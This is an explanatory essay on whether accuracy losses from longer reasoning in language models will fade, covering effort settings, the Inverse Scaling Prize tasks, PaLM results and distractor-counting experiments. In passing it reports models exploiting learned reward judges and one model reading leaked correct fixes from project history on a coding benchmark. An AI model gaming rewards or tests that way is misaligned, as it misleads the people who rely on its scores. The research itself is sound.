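# Whether inverse scaling with test-time compute will prove transient

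## What longer reasoning is and how its harms could pass or persist

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes a long chain of intermediate steps before it gives its answer. Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token takes computation, so a longer chain takes more. Researchers call the computation used to answer a question test-time compute, to distinguish it from the computation used in training. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were early reasoning models.

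Longer reasoning usually helps models, especially in mathematics and programming, but on some questions it makes them less accurate. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) told models that they had an apple and an orange, added an irrelevant probability and asked for the number of fruits. Several models got this wrong more often the longer they reasoned. This pattern is called inverse scaling with test-time compute. A similar pattern has reversed before. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) found that on several tasks where language models got worse as they got larger, Google's still larger PaLM did better again. Whether the harm from longer reasoning will also disappear depends on what causes it and, to a large extent, on how one measures its disappearance.

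### How a user asks for more reasoning

Anthropic's Claude app has an effort menu beside the send button, with levels from low to max. Programmers set reasoning effort through a parameter. OpenAI describes its version as a guide to how much the model thinks, with values that depend on the model and can run from none to max. Anthropic's documentation page *Effort* calls the setting "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, a model skips reasoning on simple requests at low effort and almost always reasons at high effort, but no level guarantees a token count. The setting changes the typical length of the reasoning, but the actual length still varies from question to question.

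Companies implement the setting in different ways. OpenAI trained its open gpt-oss models to respond to a phrase such as "Reasoning: low" in the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model). The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states only that a higher level lengthens the average reasoning chain. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) collected several other methods. Qwen3 enforces a token budget by interrupting the reasoning. DeepSeek-V4 learns from specialist models that DeepSeek trained with different length penalties. Kimi K3 loses reward in training when it exceeds a budget for the problem, and Thinking Machines Lab trains Inkling with a numerical effort value and a penalty per token. Sun and colleagues point out that, because these methods work largely through rewards that depend on length, they don't guarantee that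 a higher setting beats a lower one on any given question.

An effort level such as "high" can also produce different amounts of thinking on different models. Anthropic warns that this is true of Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The default level can change too, and it went from high on Claude Opus 5 to medium on Claude Opus 5.5. A chart that compares two generations "at high effort" or "at the default" may therefore compare quite different lengths of reasoning.

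### Rewards for answers that a program can check

Models learn to reason at length largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. For reasoning, the reward often comes from a program that compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or runs the model's code against tests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, defines reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as training on tasks whose outcomes can be checked automatically, and notes that it does not need the human feedback that an earlier method relied on.

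The reward in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) shows how narrow the check can be. For a first version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the researchers trained on mathematics, code and logic with

Reward = Reward(accuracy) + Reward(format)

and gave the two terms equal weight. The accuracy term depends on whether the response is correct, the format term on whether it follows a required layout. The researchers left out any learned judge of the reasoning, because models in large-scale training tend to find ways to exploit such judges. So nothing in the sum depends on whether the steps were sound, or on how many there were. The average response grew longer during training all the same, presumably because longer attempts came out right more often on problems of this sort.

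*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) observes that work following R1-Zero stayed with mathematics and code, where ready-made checks exist, and tries to extend the method to fields without them. But reasoning models do not learn only from checkable answers. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey with later additions, describes the training stages of the full DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek first fine-tuned a base model on curated examples of long reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning with only rule-based rewards. It then fine-tuned the model again to restore general abilities. The last stage of reinforcement learning added a learned model of preferences about helpfulness and safety, after the model had already learned to reason at length.

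### One long chain or many answers

A system can also use more computation by drawing many answers to one question and choosing among them. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish three procedures that go by the same name: extending one chain of reasoning, completing many chains and then voting on or checking the answers, and searching over unfinished chains while dropping the weak ones. They object to plotting all three against a single "budget" because the procedures fail in different ways.

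Voting favors whichever answer is already the most common. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a single attempt is right 60% of the time. A majority vote over five independent attempts is then right about 68% of the time. If a single attempt is right only 40% of the time, the vote is right about 32% of the time. These attempts don't influence one another, whereas each step in a single chain becomes part of the text from which the next step follows. A mistaken idea near the start can therefore affect everything after it, and, as Hariri and colleagues note, the model can recover only by revising its own reasoning within the same chain.

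*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) concludes that longer reasoning does not by itself improve results. Extra computation helps when it produces varied and relevant attempts and something reliable evaluates them. In a single chain of reasoning, the model has to supply both the attempts and the evaluation. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes how a single chain typically becomes more accurate as it lengthens, then later becomes repetitive and less accurate. Gema and colleagues studied only single chains, which are also the subject of the dispute over whether the harm will pass.

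### Inverse scaling, U-shapes and two axes

Hariri and colleagues write G(B) for the expected score of a procedure with budget B, and add that the word "scaling" does not imply that G keeps rising. Inverse scaling means G falls as B grows, and U-shaped scaling means G falls and then rises. Both terms were first used to describe how scores change with model size, and they still apply there.

Wei and colleagues offer an explanation, which they call speculative, for the U-shape over model size. In their account, the prompt suggests a distractor task that is easier or more familiar than the one it sets. Small models can do neither task, medium-sized models can do the distractor task and so score worse than small ones, and large models ignore the distractor. The recovery can be partial, and on many of the U-shaped tasks the largest model did no better than the smallest. *Inverse Scaling* (2023),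 the report on a prize contest for tasks of this kind, also describes one task with the opposite pattern, on which models improved with size and then got worse.

A convenient measure of the effect of longer reasoning is the effort difference, a model's score at high effort minus its score at low effort on the same task. A negative value is inverse scaling. The measure is coarse because it leaves out the effort levels in between. On *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of data work in large companies, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 18.3 at low effort, 26.9 at medium and 26.2 at high. Its effort difference is +7.9 points even though its score fell slightly from medium to high. Qwen 3.8 Max also fell, from 26.3 at medium to 24.4 at high, but worse reasoning may not be the only cause. Longer reasoning fills the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) sooner, and all 65 runs that exhausted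 the window were Qwen's. The GPT-6 and Claude models improved with each increase in effort, so longer reasoning mostly helped on this benchmark.

People easily confuse the effect of more reasoning within one model with the difference between earlier and later models at the same effort. Anthropic remarks that Claude Fable 5 at lower effort often outperforms earlier models at extra-high effort. That is a comparison between models, and it leaves open whether Fable 5 itself does better or worse as its effort rises. Claiming that the harm is transient involves both comparisons, because it means that the effect of more reasoning on scores, negative in earlier models, becomes zero or positive in later ones. A newer model can score higher at every effort level and still lose as much from added reasoning as its predecessor did. Similarly, if one model's score dips at 4,000 tokens and recovers at 16,000,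 that U-shape is not evidence that its successors no longer dip.

### Whether length causes the errors

Gema and colleagues used two designs. In controlled overthinking, they asked models for different amounts of reasoning and compared the average scores. In natural overthinking, they did not mention a budget. They sampled five answers to each question, ranked them by length and compared accuracy across the ranks. The natural design avoids any side effects that telling a model to keep thinking might have, but it cannot show on its own that length lowers accuracy.

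*Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests, found that OpenAI's gpt-oss models did better at high effort than at medium, but wrote more tokens on the questions they got wrong. Longer chains can therefore accompany errors without causing them. Hard questions presumably lead to both longer chains and more errors. Comparing several answers to the same question removes the effect of difficulty, but *Thinking Long, but Short* gives another explanation, drawn from earlier work by Muennighoff and colleagues, that a chain that starts well reaches the answer quickly, while one that starts badly runs long as the model tries to correct course.

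Chance can also produce results that look like inverse scaling. Sun and colleagues raised GPT-5.6-sol, an OpenAI model, from high to extra-high effort on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. The model failed eight tasks it had solved at high effort and solved five it had failed, so its total fell from 76 to 73 of 89. But they ran each task only once per effort level, and when they ran a different benchmark four times, such reversals occurred about as often as chance would produce. They therefore don't claim that higher effort lowered the odds of solving any particular task. Gema and colleagues count a trend as inverse only if accuracy changes by more than 2% and the confidence intervals do not overlap.

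### The two views and their predictions

On the transient view, models go wrong over long reasoning because they are not yet good enough at telling what matters. The view holds that this skill grows with general ability, much as Wei and colleagues suppose for distractor tasks, so the effort difference should approach zero or turn positive in later models. Testing this prediction requires new tasks, because developers can train models to pass known ones. It also requires models that weren't trained specifically against the weakness, because otherwise its disappearance would show only that targeted training can fix it. The precedent from model size supports the transient view less than it seems to. Gema and colleagues tried the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks on reasoning models and found little inverse scaling with reasoning length, which suggests that increasing model size and increasing reasoning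 length bring out different failures.

The mismatch view attributes the harm to training rewards. In a mathematics problem, most of the numbers are useful, persistence helps, and familiar wording usually signals a familiar method. A model rewarded for solving such problems may learn to use everything in the prompt, keep searching, and apply a known procedure. Gema and colleagues suggest that current training may encourage flawed strategies of this sort. The same habits could do harm in judgment tasks, which require weighing evidence or relevance and have no mechanical procedure that gives the answer. The view therefore predicts that the effort difference will shrink on tasks where a program can check the answer and persist on tasks where none can.

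The transient and mismatch views both allow the harm to fade on tasks a program can easily check, such as counting an apple and an orange, so fading there favours neither view. They differ on judgment tasks. If the effort difference stays negative on those tasks through several model generations in which it is no longer negative on checkable ones, that would be strong evidence against the transient view. There would be strong evidence against the mismatch view if the negative difference disappeared from both kinds of task at the same pace, with no change in what training rewards.

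That last condition is hard to check because outsiders seldom know what a company rewarded. The mismatch view holds only that the harm lasts as long as the training does, so a developer who found a good reward for judgment could end the harm without refuting the view. Another difficulty is that scoring a judgment task requires accepted answers, which usually means human labels, and a developer can train on those labels once they exist.

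### Four ways a harm can vanish from a chart

If a later model shows a smaller effort difference, the most encouraging explanation is that it reasons better. Given the same irrelevant detail, it reasons about it at the same length but then disregards it.

The model may instead have reasoned less at the same effort setting. Gema and colleagues think shorter reasoning chains may partly explain why the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 held steady on the counting questions. Users still benefit if a model stops in time, but the weakness could return whenever something makes it reason for longer. Finding out whether a model reasoned less requires a count of its reasoning tokens, because the name of the effort level doesn't show how many it used.

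Familiarity with the test could also hide a harm from longer reasoning. A model that has memorised an answer needs no reasoning to reach it and will get it right at every effort level. A leak can also favour high effort, because the model may look up more answers there. Sun and colleagues found this with SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks whose original version included each software project's history, which sometimes contained the correct fix. GPT-5.6-sol read that fix on 15.9% of the tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at extra-high. In a corrected version, which removed the history and restricted network access, its success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

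Last, scores may reach a ceiling. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) tested models on choosing the right meaning of a word in context. Between the lowest and highest effort levels, the weak GPT-5 Nano rose from 77.0% to 84.3%, while GPT-5.5 rose from 95.0% to 95.6% and Grok 4.3 fell from 93.1% to 92.9%. Effort may matter less to strong models on this task, but the ceiling could also explain the small changes. A model at 95% can gain at most five points, and if a model makes few mistakes at every effort level, its scores can't differ much in either direction. Gema and colleagues classify such curves separately, as "saturated".

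### An invented example

Take two models that do not exist, an older and a newer one, on the same test.

| Invented figures | Correct at low effort | Correct at high effort | Effort difference | Errors, low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 90% | 80% | −10 points | 10% to 20% |
| Newer model | 97% | 95% | −2 points | 3% to 5% |

The accuracy lost to higher reasoning effort, in percentage points, is four fifths smaller in the newer model than in the older one. But higher effort still raises the newer model's errors by two thirds, compared with doubling them in the older one. Users can estimate how many extra mistakes to expect from the loss in percentage points. The relative increase in errors is more useful to researchers, because it measures how strongly longer reasoning still pushes the model towards error. It is also the more worrying figure when judging whether the weakness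 has passed, and a chart of accuracy does not show it.

The newer model's figures may also be noise. On a test of 200 questions, it would make 6 errors at low effort and 10 at high effort, a gap that could easily arise by chance. If we treat the two runs as independent, the test would need nearly 800 questions for a two-point gap to reach two standard errors. A drop of exactly 2% also would not count as inverse scaling under Gema and colleagues' threshold.

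A further test could separate the explanations. A researcher would write new questions of the same kind, hard enough that the newer model scores about 90% at low effort, and record how many tokens each model spends. If the effort difference returns to something like 10 points, either the ceiling or familiarity had been hiding it. The researcher could then try a second set of new questions, no harder than the old ones. The difference would return on that set if familiarity had hidden it, but stay small if the ceiling had. If the difference stays near zero on the harder questions but returns when the newer model is made to reason as long as the older one did, the newer model had merely been reasoning less. The reasoning itself has improved only if the difference stays near zero on new questions, away from the ceiling and at matched lengths.

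Researchers have to be careful about how they make the questions harder. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), a study of inference to the best explanation, compared low and high effort in gpt-oss-20b. High effort raised accuracy from 53.8% to 69.2% on the third of the items that people found hardest, but brought no such advantage on the easiest third. High effort would therefore help on questions that need more steps, and that benefit could cancel the harm the test is meant to detect. It is safer to add irrelevant or misleading material and keep the true task as simple as it was.

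## Larger models and the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks

The main precedent for inverse scaling going away comes from model size. In 2022 Ian McKenzie, Ethan Perez and other researchers ran the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which language models do worse as they get larger. They suspected that such tasks exist because language models are trained to predict text that people wrote, and a model that does this well also predicts people's mistakes and clichés.

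### The contest and its eleven winning tasks

The contest ran from June 27 to October 27, 2022, according to the organisers' announcement, *Inverse Scaling Prize Second Round Winners* (2022). It drew 99 submissions over two rounds. Each contestant supplied at least 300 examples and a plot of how OpenAI's GPT-3 models performed on them. The organisers then ran the tasks on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind to exclude tasks that only exploited quirks of GPT-3. They also had people answer a sample of each task to check the answer key, because a true-or-false quiz with a reversed key would almost certainly show inverse scaling too. On every winning task, people's answers matched the key at least 98% of the time. Eleven tasks won third prizes of $5,000. Nobody won a second prize or the $100,000 grand prize, mostly because the submissions did not show convincingly enough that the failures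 would matter in practice.

In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie and colleagues propose four causes for the failures. One is a conflict between the prompt and what the model remembers from training. In Resisting Correction, the model must repeat a sentence without fixing its typo. In Memo Trap, it must write a famous phrase with a new ending, and in Redefine, it must use a new value for a familiar symbol. Another is imitation of human error. In Modus Tollens, the model is given a valid argument (if John has a pet, he has a dog; he has no dog; so he has no pet) and must judge whether the conclusion is correct. People often get arguments of this form wrong.

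Four tasks contain an easier task that a model can mistake for the real one. NeQA adds "not" to ordinary quiz questions. In Sig Figs, the model must round a number to significant figures, and the wrong answer is rounded to decimal places. In Pattern Match Suppression, the model must give an alternating sequence an unexpected ending. Into the Unknown requires the model to choose which of two facts would help explain an event, when one only repeats information already in the prompt.

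The remaining cause is misleading examples in the prompt. Hindsight Neglect gives ten solved examples about whether a bet was the right decision, and in all ten the good bets won and the bad bets lost. It then describes a bet that won despite a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5. Taking it was a bad decision, but a model that has picked up the pattern will call it a good one. Repetitive Algebra gives nine problems with the same answer, then one with a different answer, and finally one with the same answer as the first nine.

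Most of these tasks are easy for people. One NeQA prompt begins by introducing multiple-choice questions about common sense and then asks "A beagle is not a type of _____?", with dog and pigeon as the options. The right answer is pigeon. One Redefine prompt begins "Redefine π as 462" and asks for the first digit of π, with 4 and 3 as the options. The right answer is 4.

### The results on PaLM

Wei and colleagues ran the eleven tasks on four sizes of Google's PaLM, from 1 billion to 540 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training). Training the largest took about 2,500 zettaFLOPs (one zettaFLOP is 10²¹ arithmetic operations), compared with about 560 for Chinchilla, the most heavily trained of the earlier models. The table gives PaLM's results on the ten tasks scored by accuracy, with the label Wei and colleagues gave each curve.

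| Task | Proposed cause | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B | Curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | Memory against prompt | 92.6% | 72.8% | 76.7% | 82.7% | U-shaped |
| Memo Trap | Memory against prompt | 54.6% | 33.5% | 31.0% | 40.2% | U-shaped |
| Redefine | Memory against prompt | 71.5% | 64.7% | 56.7% | 44.1% | Inverse |
| Modus Tollens | Human error | 100.0% | 0.0% | 57.7% | 76.0% | U-shaped |
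| NeQA | Easier task | 43.7% | 46.3% | 29.0% | 40.0% | U-shaped |
| Sig Figs | Easier task | 40.8% | 37.8% | 26.8% | 59.9% | U-shaped |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Easier task | 4.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | Inverse |
| Into the Unknown | Easier task | 50.4% | 49.6% | 36.0% | 36.7% | Inverse |
| Hindsight Neglect | Misleading examples | 46.7% | 20.0% | 44.8% | 88.3% | U-shaped |
| Repetitive Algebra | Misleading examples | 22.0% | 39.9% | 44.6% | 90.6% | Positive |

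Including the eleventh task, which also stayed inverse, six tasks are U-shaped, four are inverse and one is positive. But the largest model scored higher than the smallest on only two of the six U-shaped tasks, Sig Figs and Hindsight Neglect. On NeQA and Memo Trap, which offer two options each, PaLM 540B scored below the 50% expected from guessing.

Some of the curves are also hard to interpret. The correct answer to every Modus Tollens question is "Yes", so a model that always says "Yes" scores 100% and one that always says "No" scores 0%. The curve may reflect a change in how readily models say "Yes" more than a change in their logic. PaLM 1B is also a weak starting point, because it was trained on 40 billion tokens, compared with 780 billion for the other three sizes. Without it, the PaLM curves for Resisting Correction, Modus Tollens and Hindsight Neglect would only rise. Other model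 families did get worse on those tasks as they grew, but PaLM's own decline depends on one lightly trained model.

Wei and colleagues' count of U-shaped tasks changed between versions of their paper. They used altered prompts in the first version and the contest's exact prompts in the second, where they reported that two of the four first-round tasks were U-shaped. The correct number was three, but Wei had swapped PaLM 62B's scores on two tasks. A commenter on *Inverse Scaling Prize Second Round Winners* quotes a later version that lists nine U-shaped tasks among those scored by accuracy. The final version lists six. A task's label depends partly on how large a rise counts as a recovery. For instance, Wei and colleagues label Into the Unknown inverse even though its score rose by 0.7 points between PaLM 62B and 540B.

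### The distractor-task hypothesis

Wei and colleagues apply their distractor account to all eleven tasks. In the beagle question, the distractor is the same question without "not". A small model's answers are close to random. A medium-sized model can identify a beagle as a dog but doesn't process the negation, so it picks "dog" with some confidence and scores below chance. A large model also processes the "not", so it picks "pigeon". In Hindsight Neglect, the distractor is judging a bet by its outcome, and in Redefine, it is using the ordinary meaning of π.

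For a question with two options, simple arithmetic produces this U-shape. Let *a* be the chance that a model would answer the plain question correctly, and *n* the chance that it takes the negation into account. If the two are independent, its accuracy on the negated question is

accuracy = *na* + (1 − *n*)(1 − *a*) = ½ + 2(*n* − ½)(*a* − ½)

A model that guesses on the plain question (*a* = 0.5) scores 50% whatever *n* is. With *a* = 0.8 and *n* = 0.2, accuracy falls to 32%. With *a* = 0.95 and *n* = 0.9, it rises to 86%. Knowing more therefore lowers the score when *n* is below one half and raises it when *n* is above. The curve turns up only if models acquire the second skill, which the formula does not guarantee.

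Wei and colleagues did not test their hypothesis. They add that measuring the distractor task alone would be an imperfect test, because skill at the distractor task can also help with the true task. In the beagle question, for example, a model has to know that a beagle is a dog to rule that answer out.

For negation, Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023) came closer to a test in *Beyond Positive Scaling*. The group included both people who had submitted NeQA to the contest. They ran negated questions on four families of models. In the two GPT-3 families, they also separately measured how well the models answered the original questions and how well they told original questions from negated ones. Question answering improved steadily with size, while the ability to tell the questions apart stayed low and then rose sharply at some size. The combined score was U-shaped if that rise came within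 the range of sizes they tested, and kept falling if it didn't.

Zhang and colleagues could also move the turning point by changing the prompt. With a plain prompt, three of the four model families showed inverse scaling. With worked examples that included reasoning, all four improved with size, and the original GPT-3 series went from inverse to U-shaped to positive scaling as the prompts got stronger. This is good evidence that the distractor account applies to negation. However, the test favoured that account, because they drew its 100 questions from those whose original versions larger models answered better. The result also doesn't establish that the other ten tasks work the same way.

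A U-shaped average can also arise without a distractor. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes small models trained to count, with many training runs at each size. Average accuracy fell and then rose as the models got wider. But among the runs that reached at least 50% accuracy, wider models were better throughout, so the dip came from a change in how often training succeeded. Wei and colleagues had only one PaLM model of each size, so their curves can't show whether a dip has this cause or comes from a distractor.

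### One example, and written-out reasoning

If a distractor misleads the model, a solved example should help. Wei and colleagues added one to each prompt, picked at random from the same dataset, and the four tasks that had still shown inverse scaling all became U-shaped or flat. PaLM 540B's accuracy rose from 44.1% to 69.1% on Redefine and from 0.1% to 24.4% on Pattern Match Suppression. However, the choice of example mattered. When every prompt used the same handwritten example, Pattern Match Suppression still showed inverse scaling, and PaLM 540B scored only 0.2%.

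Wei and colleagues also tried the handwritten examples with the reasoning spelled out, which led the model to write its own steps before answering. This technique, chain-of-thought prompting, came before reasoning models, and the change in score it produces resembles an effort difference. For PaLM 540B, the score rose on seven of the ten tasks, barely changed on Resisting Correction and fell on two. The table gives the change at three model sizes for four of the tasks, calculated from the scores they reported.

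| Change from writing out the reasoning, in points | 8B | 62B | 540B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into the Unknown | +3.8 | +32.0 | +35.9 |
| NeQA | −2.0 | +36.6 | +27.3 |
| Repetitive Algebra | +29.1 | +14.4 | −14.8 |
| Sig Figs | +2.9 | −16.9 | −40.3 |

On the first two tasks, reasoning improved the larger models' scores much more than PaLM 8B's, as the transient view would predict. On the last two, reasoning helped PaLM 8B and harmed PaLM 540B. Part of this loss may come from the scoring. When the model wrote no steps, the researchers took the option to which it gave the higher probability, but when it did write steps, it had to state its answer in exactly the expected form. Even so, a drop of 40 points on a rounding exercise is large, and Wei and colleagues barely discuss it. The drop also came before developers used verifiable rewards to train models to reason at length, so if it is real, such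 training can't be the only reason that reasoning sometimes hurts.

### The tasks on later models

McKenzie and colleagues did not expect all the trends to reverse. They thought recovery was plausible where the cause was an easier task or misleading examples, because a more capable model could eventually work out the intended task. They found the trend harder to predict where the cause was memorized text or human error, because a larger model might learn when to trust the prompt or might rely more heavily on its training text. They thought prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in text it should only process, was likely to persist.

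Early results from OpenAI's GPT-4 fitted these expectations fairly well. It did well on Into the Unknown, Repetitive Algebra and Modus Tollens, had mixed results on Pattern Match Suppression, and did worse on Memo Trap than every GPT-3 model. The organisers got these results through private correspondence and knew little about the models. OpenAI announced that GPT-4 scored about 100% on Hindsight Neglect, where accuracy had fallen across three sizes of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. A commenter on the second-round announcement pointed out that OpenAI might have trained GPT-4 specifically to avoid such mistakes, and suggested that future contests keep half of their tasks secret.

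In 2025, Gema and colleagues reran nine of the tasks on Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini and o3. They varied the amount of reasoning they asked for, so they were testing the effect of reasoning length rather than model size. All three models improved with more reasoning on Resisting Correction. On Redefine, Sonnet 4 improved and the other two stayed about level. None of the three changed much on NeQA or Into the Unknown. The exception was Memo Trap, where Sonnet 4 did worse with reasoning than without it, although o4-mini and o3 improved. Sonnet 4's accuracy did not keep falling as its reasoning got longer, so the harm came from using any reasoning rather than from using more of it.

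This is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. On Modus Tollens all three models stayed above 98% at every length, and on Hindsight Neglect and Repetitive Algebra most were nearly perfect, so those tasks were unlikely to reveal a small harm. The organisers had published the datasets in 2022, so developers had time to train on them, deliberately or not. Gema and colleagues also left out Sig Figs, the task where written-out reasoning had hurt PaLM 540B most. Nobody seems to have published a comparable rerun on 2026 models.

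Studies of similar tasks suggest that making models larger has not removed the problem. *Pitfalls of Scale* (Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) gave new values to well-known physical constants and units of measure, much as Redefine does with π. Larger models did worse and were more confident in their wrong answers. Prompt style affected the results but did not stop models from falling back on memorised values. Together with GPT-4's result on Memo Trap and PaLM's on Redefine, this suggests that failures caused by conflicts between memory and the prompt outlast the others.

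*On the Limits of Scale* (2026) extends the search for inverse scaling to models that take both images and text. It reports 375 cases across all four model families and every benchmark in the study, although overall scores mostly rose with size. The cases fall into 171 combinations of a model family and a subtask, and in 87% of these combinations accuracy did not fall steadily. The study compares this to the U-shaped curves found in language models. But the 87% also includes any curves that rise and then fall or are merely noisy, so it doesn't estimate how often performance recovers. Some subtasks are also very small. A difference of five correct answers is 25 percentage points on a subtask with 20 questions but less than half a point on one with 1,109.

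Model size and response length may also interact. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) finds inverse scaling with size on 7.7% of benchmark problems and attributes it to the way models respond to the prompt, not to a limit on what larger models can do. If requiring short answers can put the larger models back ahead, as the title indicates, some of the harm that researchers attribute to size may come from how much larger models write.

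### From size to length

The precedent bears only on later models, in which extra reasoning tokens might have a different effect. PaLM 540B has different parameters from PaLM 62B and had much more training, so it can have skills that the smaller model lacks. A model that reasons for longer keeps the same parameters. It can apply a skill it already has, as PaLM apparently did when written-out reasoning raised its NeQA score to 89.0%, but it can't acquire one from further training halfway through an answer.

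A looser reading of the formula for negated questions suggests how that could happen. In this reading, *a* is how thoroughly a model works through the distracting material in a prompt, and *n* is the chance that it recognises what is relevant. If longer reasoning raises *a* and leaves *n* unchanged, it would hurt models whose *n* is below one half and help those whose *n* is above it. The effort difference would therefore change sign once later models became good enough at judging relevance. This is a simple version of the transient view. It assumes that training improves the judgment of relevance as reliably as it improves thoroughness, which nobody has tested and the mismatch view denies.

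Gema and colleagues' view that model size and reasoning length bring out different failures seems right for most of the prize tasks. Many of these tasks set the prompt against something the model has memorised, and spelling out the instruction in its reasoning gives the model a chance to detect the conflict. In the tasks where Gema and colleagues found harm, such as counting objects amid irrelevant details, the distracting material is in the prompt itself, and longer reasoning gives the model more opportunity to use it. Into the Unknown is the prize task closest to these, since its wrong answer repeats details from the prompt, and more reasoning made little difference on it. The distractor hypothesis could therefore hold for reasoning length as well as model size, but with different distractors. If so, recovery on tasks with the old distractors would predict little about tasks with the new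 ones.

PaLM also provided a cleaner test than most later models can. Google trained it before the contest opened, so it could not have learned from the winning datasets. Google also trained the three larger sizes on equal amounts of text with the same objective. Successive reasoning models differ in training data, rewards and ability, and their developers can read the papers that describe the weakness. An improvement from one generation to the next could come from any of these factors.

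How the organisers chose the tasks also limits what one can infer. They rewarded tasks on which scores fell across the models they had. Some of those scores were likely to rise again soon after the tested range, simply because a contest for falling curves selects the ones at their lowest. Testing on private models reduced this effect but could not remove it. The same effect may apply to tasks that researchers build to show harm from long reasoning, so a partial recovery on them in the next generation of models would be weak evidence that the underlying problem had gone.

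The precedent does justify distrust of extrapolation. Before PaLM, someone could reasonably have predicted from the curves for Hindsight Neglect and Redefine that larger models would keep getting worse at both tasks. That prediction would have been wrong for Hindsight Neglect and right for Redefine, at least up to 540 billion parameters, and the curves gave little sign of which trend would reverse. Trends can also reverse more than once. On Resisting Correction, the accuracy of Anthropic's largest contest model fell, rose and fell again during a single training run. McKenzie and colleagues write that they don't know how to predict the model size at which performance on a given task will recover, and nobody has yet offered a way to predict the reasoning length at which it will.

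## Counting with irrelevant details and predicting grades

Longer reasoning did little harm on the prize tasks or on ordinary arithmetic tests, so Gema and colleagues wrote new tasks to find out where it would do more. In one, a model counts two objects and has to ignore everything else in the prompt. In another, it predicts students' grades from facts about their lives and has to judge which facts matter. Gema and colleagues released the results in July 2025 and published a longer version in the journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research that December.

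They tested nine reasoning models. Three came from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4) and three from OpenAI (o3-mini, o4-mini and o3). The other three have open weights (DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's smaller Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B).

### How the counting questions work

Every prompt opens with two things, such as an apple and an orange or a fork and a spoon, and ends by asking how many there are. One to five distractors come in between. In the numerical version, a friend gives a riddle saying there is a 61% probability that the fruits are a Red Delicious apple and a Navel orange. In the code version, the friend runs a few lines of Python and claims that they relate to the fruits. One snippet divides the factorial of 3 by the greatest common divisor of 8 and 12 and rounds down to 1, so a model that treats the code as a hint will miscount. Each version has 2,500 questions,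 500 for each number of distractors.

The right answer to every counting question is 2. This makes scoring easy, but it also lets a model score 100% without recognizing that any detail is irrelevant. "An apple and an orange" suggests 2 before the reader reaches the rest of the question. A perfect score with no reasoning may therefore reflect an obvious first guess, and some of the decline with longer reasoning may come from models abandoning that guess.

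To control the length of the reasoning, Gema and colleagues gave the Claude and open-weight models a token budget, starting at zero, and told them in capital letters that they must use all of it. They also added phrases such as "think harder". For OpenAI's models, they used the built-in low, medium and high settings, which don't allow reasoning to be switched off. They ran every question three times at each budget and plotted accuracy against the average length of the reasoning each model produced. Larger budgets led to longer reasoning, but not proportionally longer.

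A model told to spend thousands of tokens counting two pieces of fruit might look for complications just because of the instruction, so the researchers added a third design, cautioned overthinking, which states a budget but tells the model that it need not use it all. All three Claude models still lost accuracy on the numerical version as they reasoned for longer, both under this design and when the prompt mentioned no budget. The instruction to keep thinking therefore can't fully explain the Claude models' losses, although Opus 4 lost less accuracy on the code version under the milder instruction.

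### Results with numbers and with code

The researchers give the fullest account of Claude Opus 4, o3 and R1.

| Version and design | Claude Opus 4 | o3 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, length requested | Nearly 100%, falling to 85–90% | Steady and nearly perfect | Noisy |
| Numbers, length chosen by the model | Similar fall | Slight fall | 70%, falling to 30% with five distractors |
| Code, length requested | Nearly perfect, falling to about 80% | Rises, from a lower level | Little change |
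| Code, length chosen by the model | Smaller fall | Rises with one distractor, rises then falls with more | Little change |

Opus 4's error rate rose from almost zero to between 10% and 15% on a question that a small child could answer. With code, it reached about 20%. These increases are large, and they appear under all three designs for the numerical version.

The code results also show that the effort difference reveals little about which model is better. OpenAI's three models improved when the researchers requested more reasoning, while Opus 4 got worse. But according to Gema and colleagues, Opus 4 was still more accurate than the OpenAI models after its decline, so someone who picked a model by its effort difference would have picked the wrong one for this task.

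R1's 40-point drop, the most striking figure in the study, is weak evidence that longer reasoning causes errors, because it compares the shortest of five answers to each question with the longest. When the researchers asked R1 for more reasoning, its accuracy didn't consistently fall. Confusion could cause both the length and the errors, as a commenter on the researchers' LessWrong summary objected. The researchers also ran R1 with its parameters rounded to 4 bits each, and this compressed version might be more easily confused than the full model.

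The written reasoning suggests what goes wrong. A model typically takes up the distractor first, considers the simple answer, then returns to the distractor and answers incorrectly. It also tries to use every piece of information in the prompt, a habit that Gema and colleagues note may be desirable in general. Adding distractors lengthened the Claude models' reasoning and lowered their accuracy, even though the question itself got no harder.

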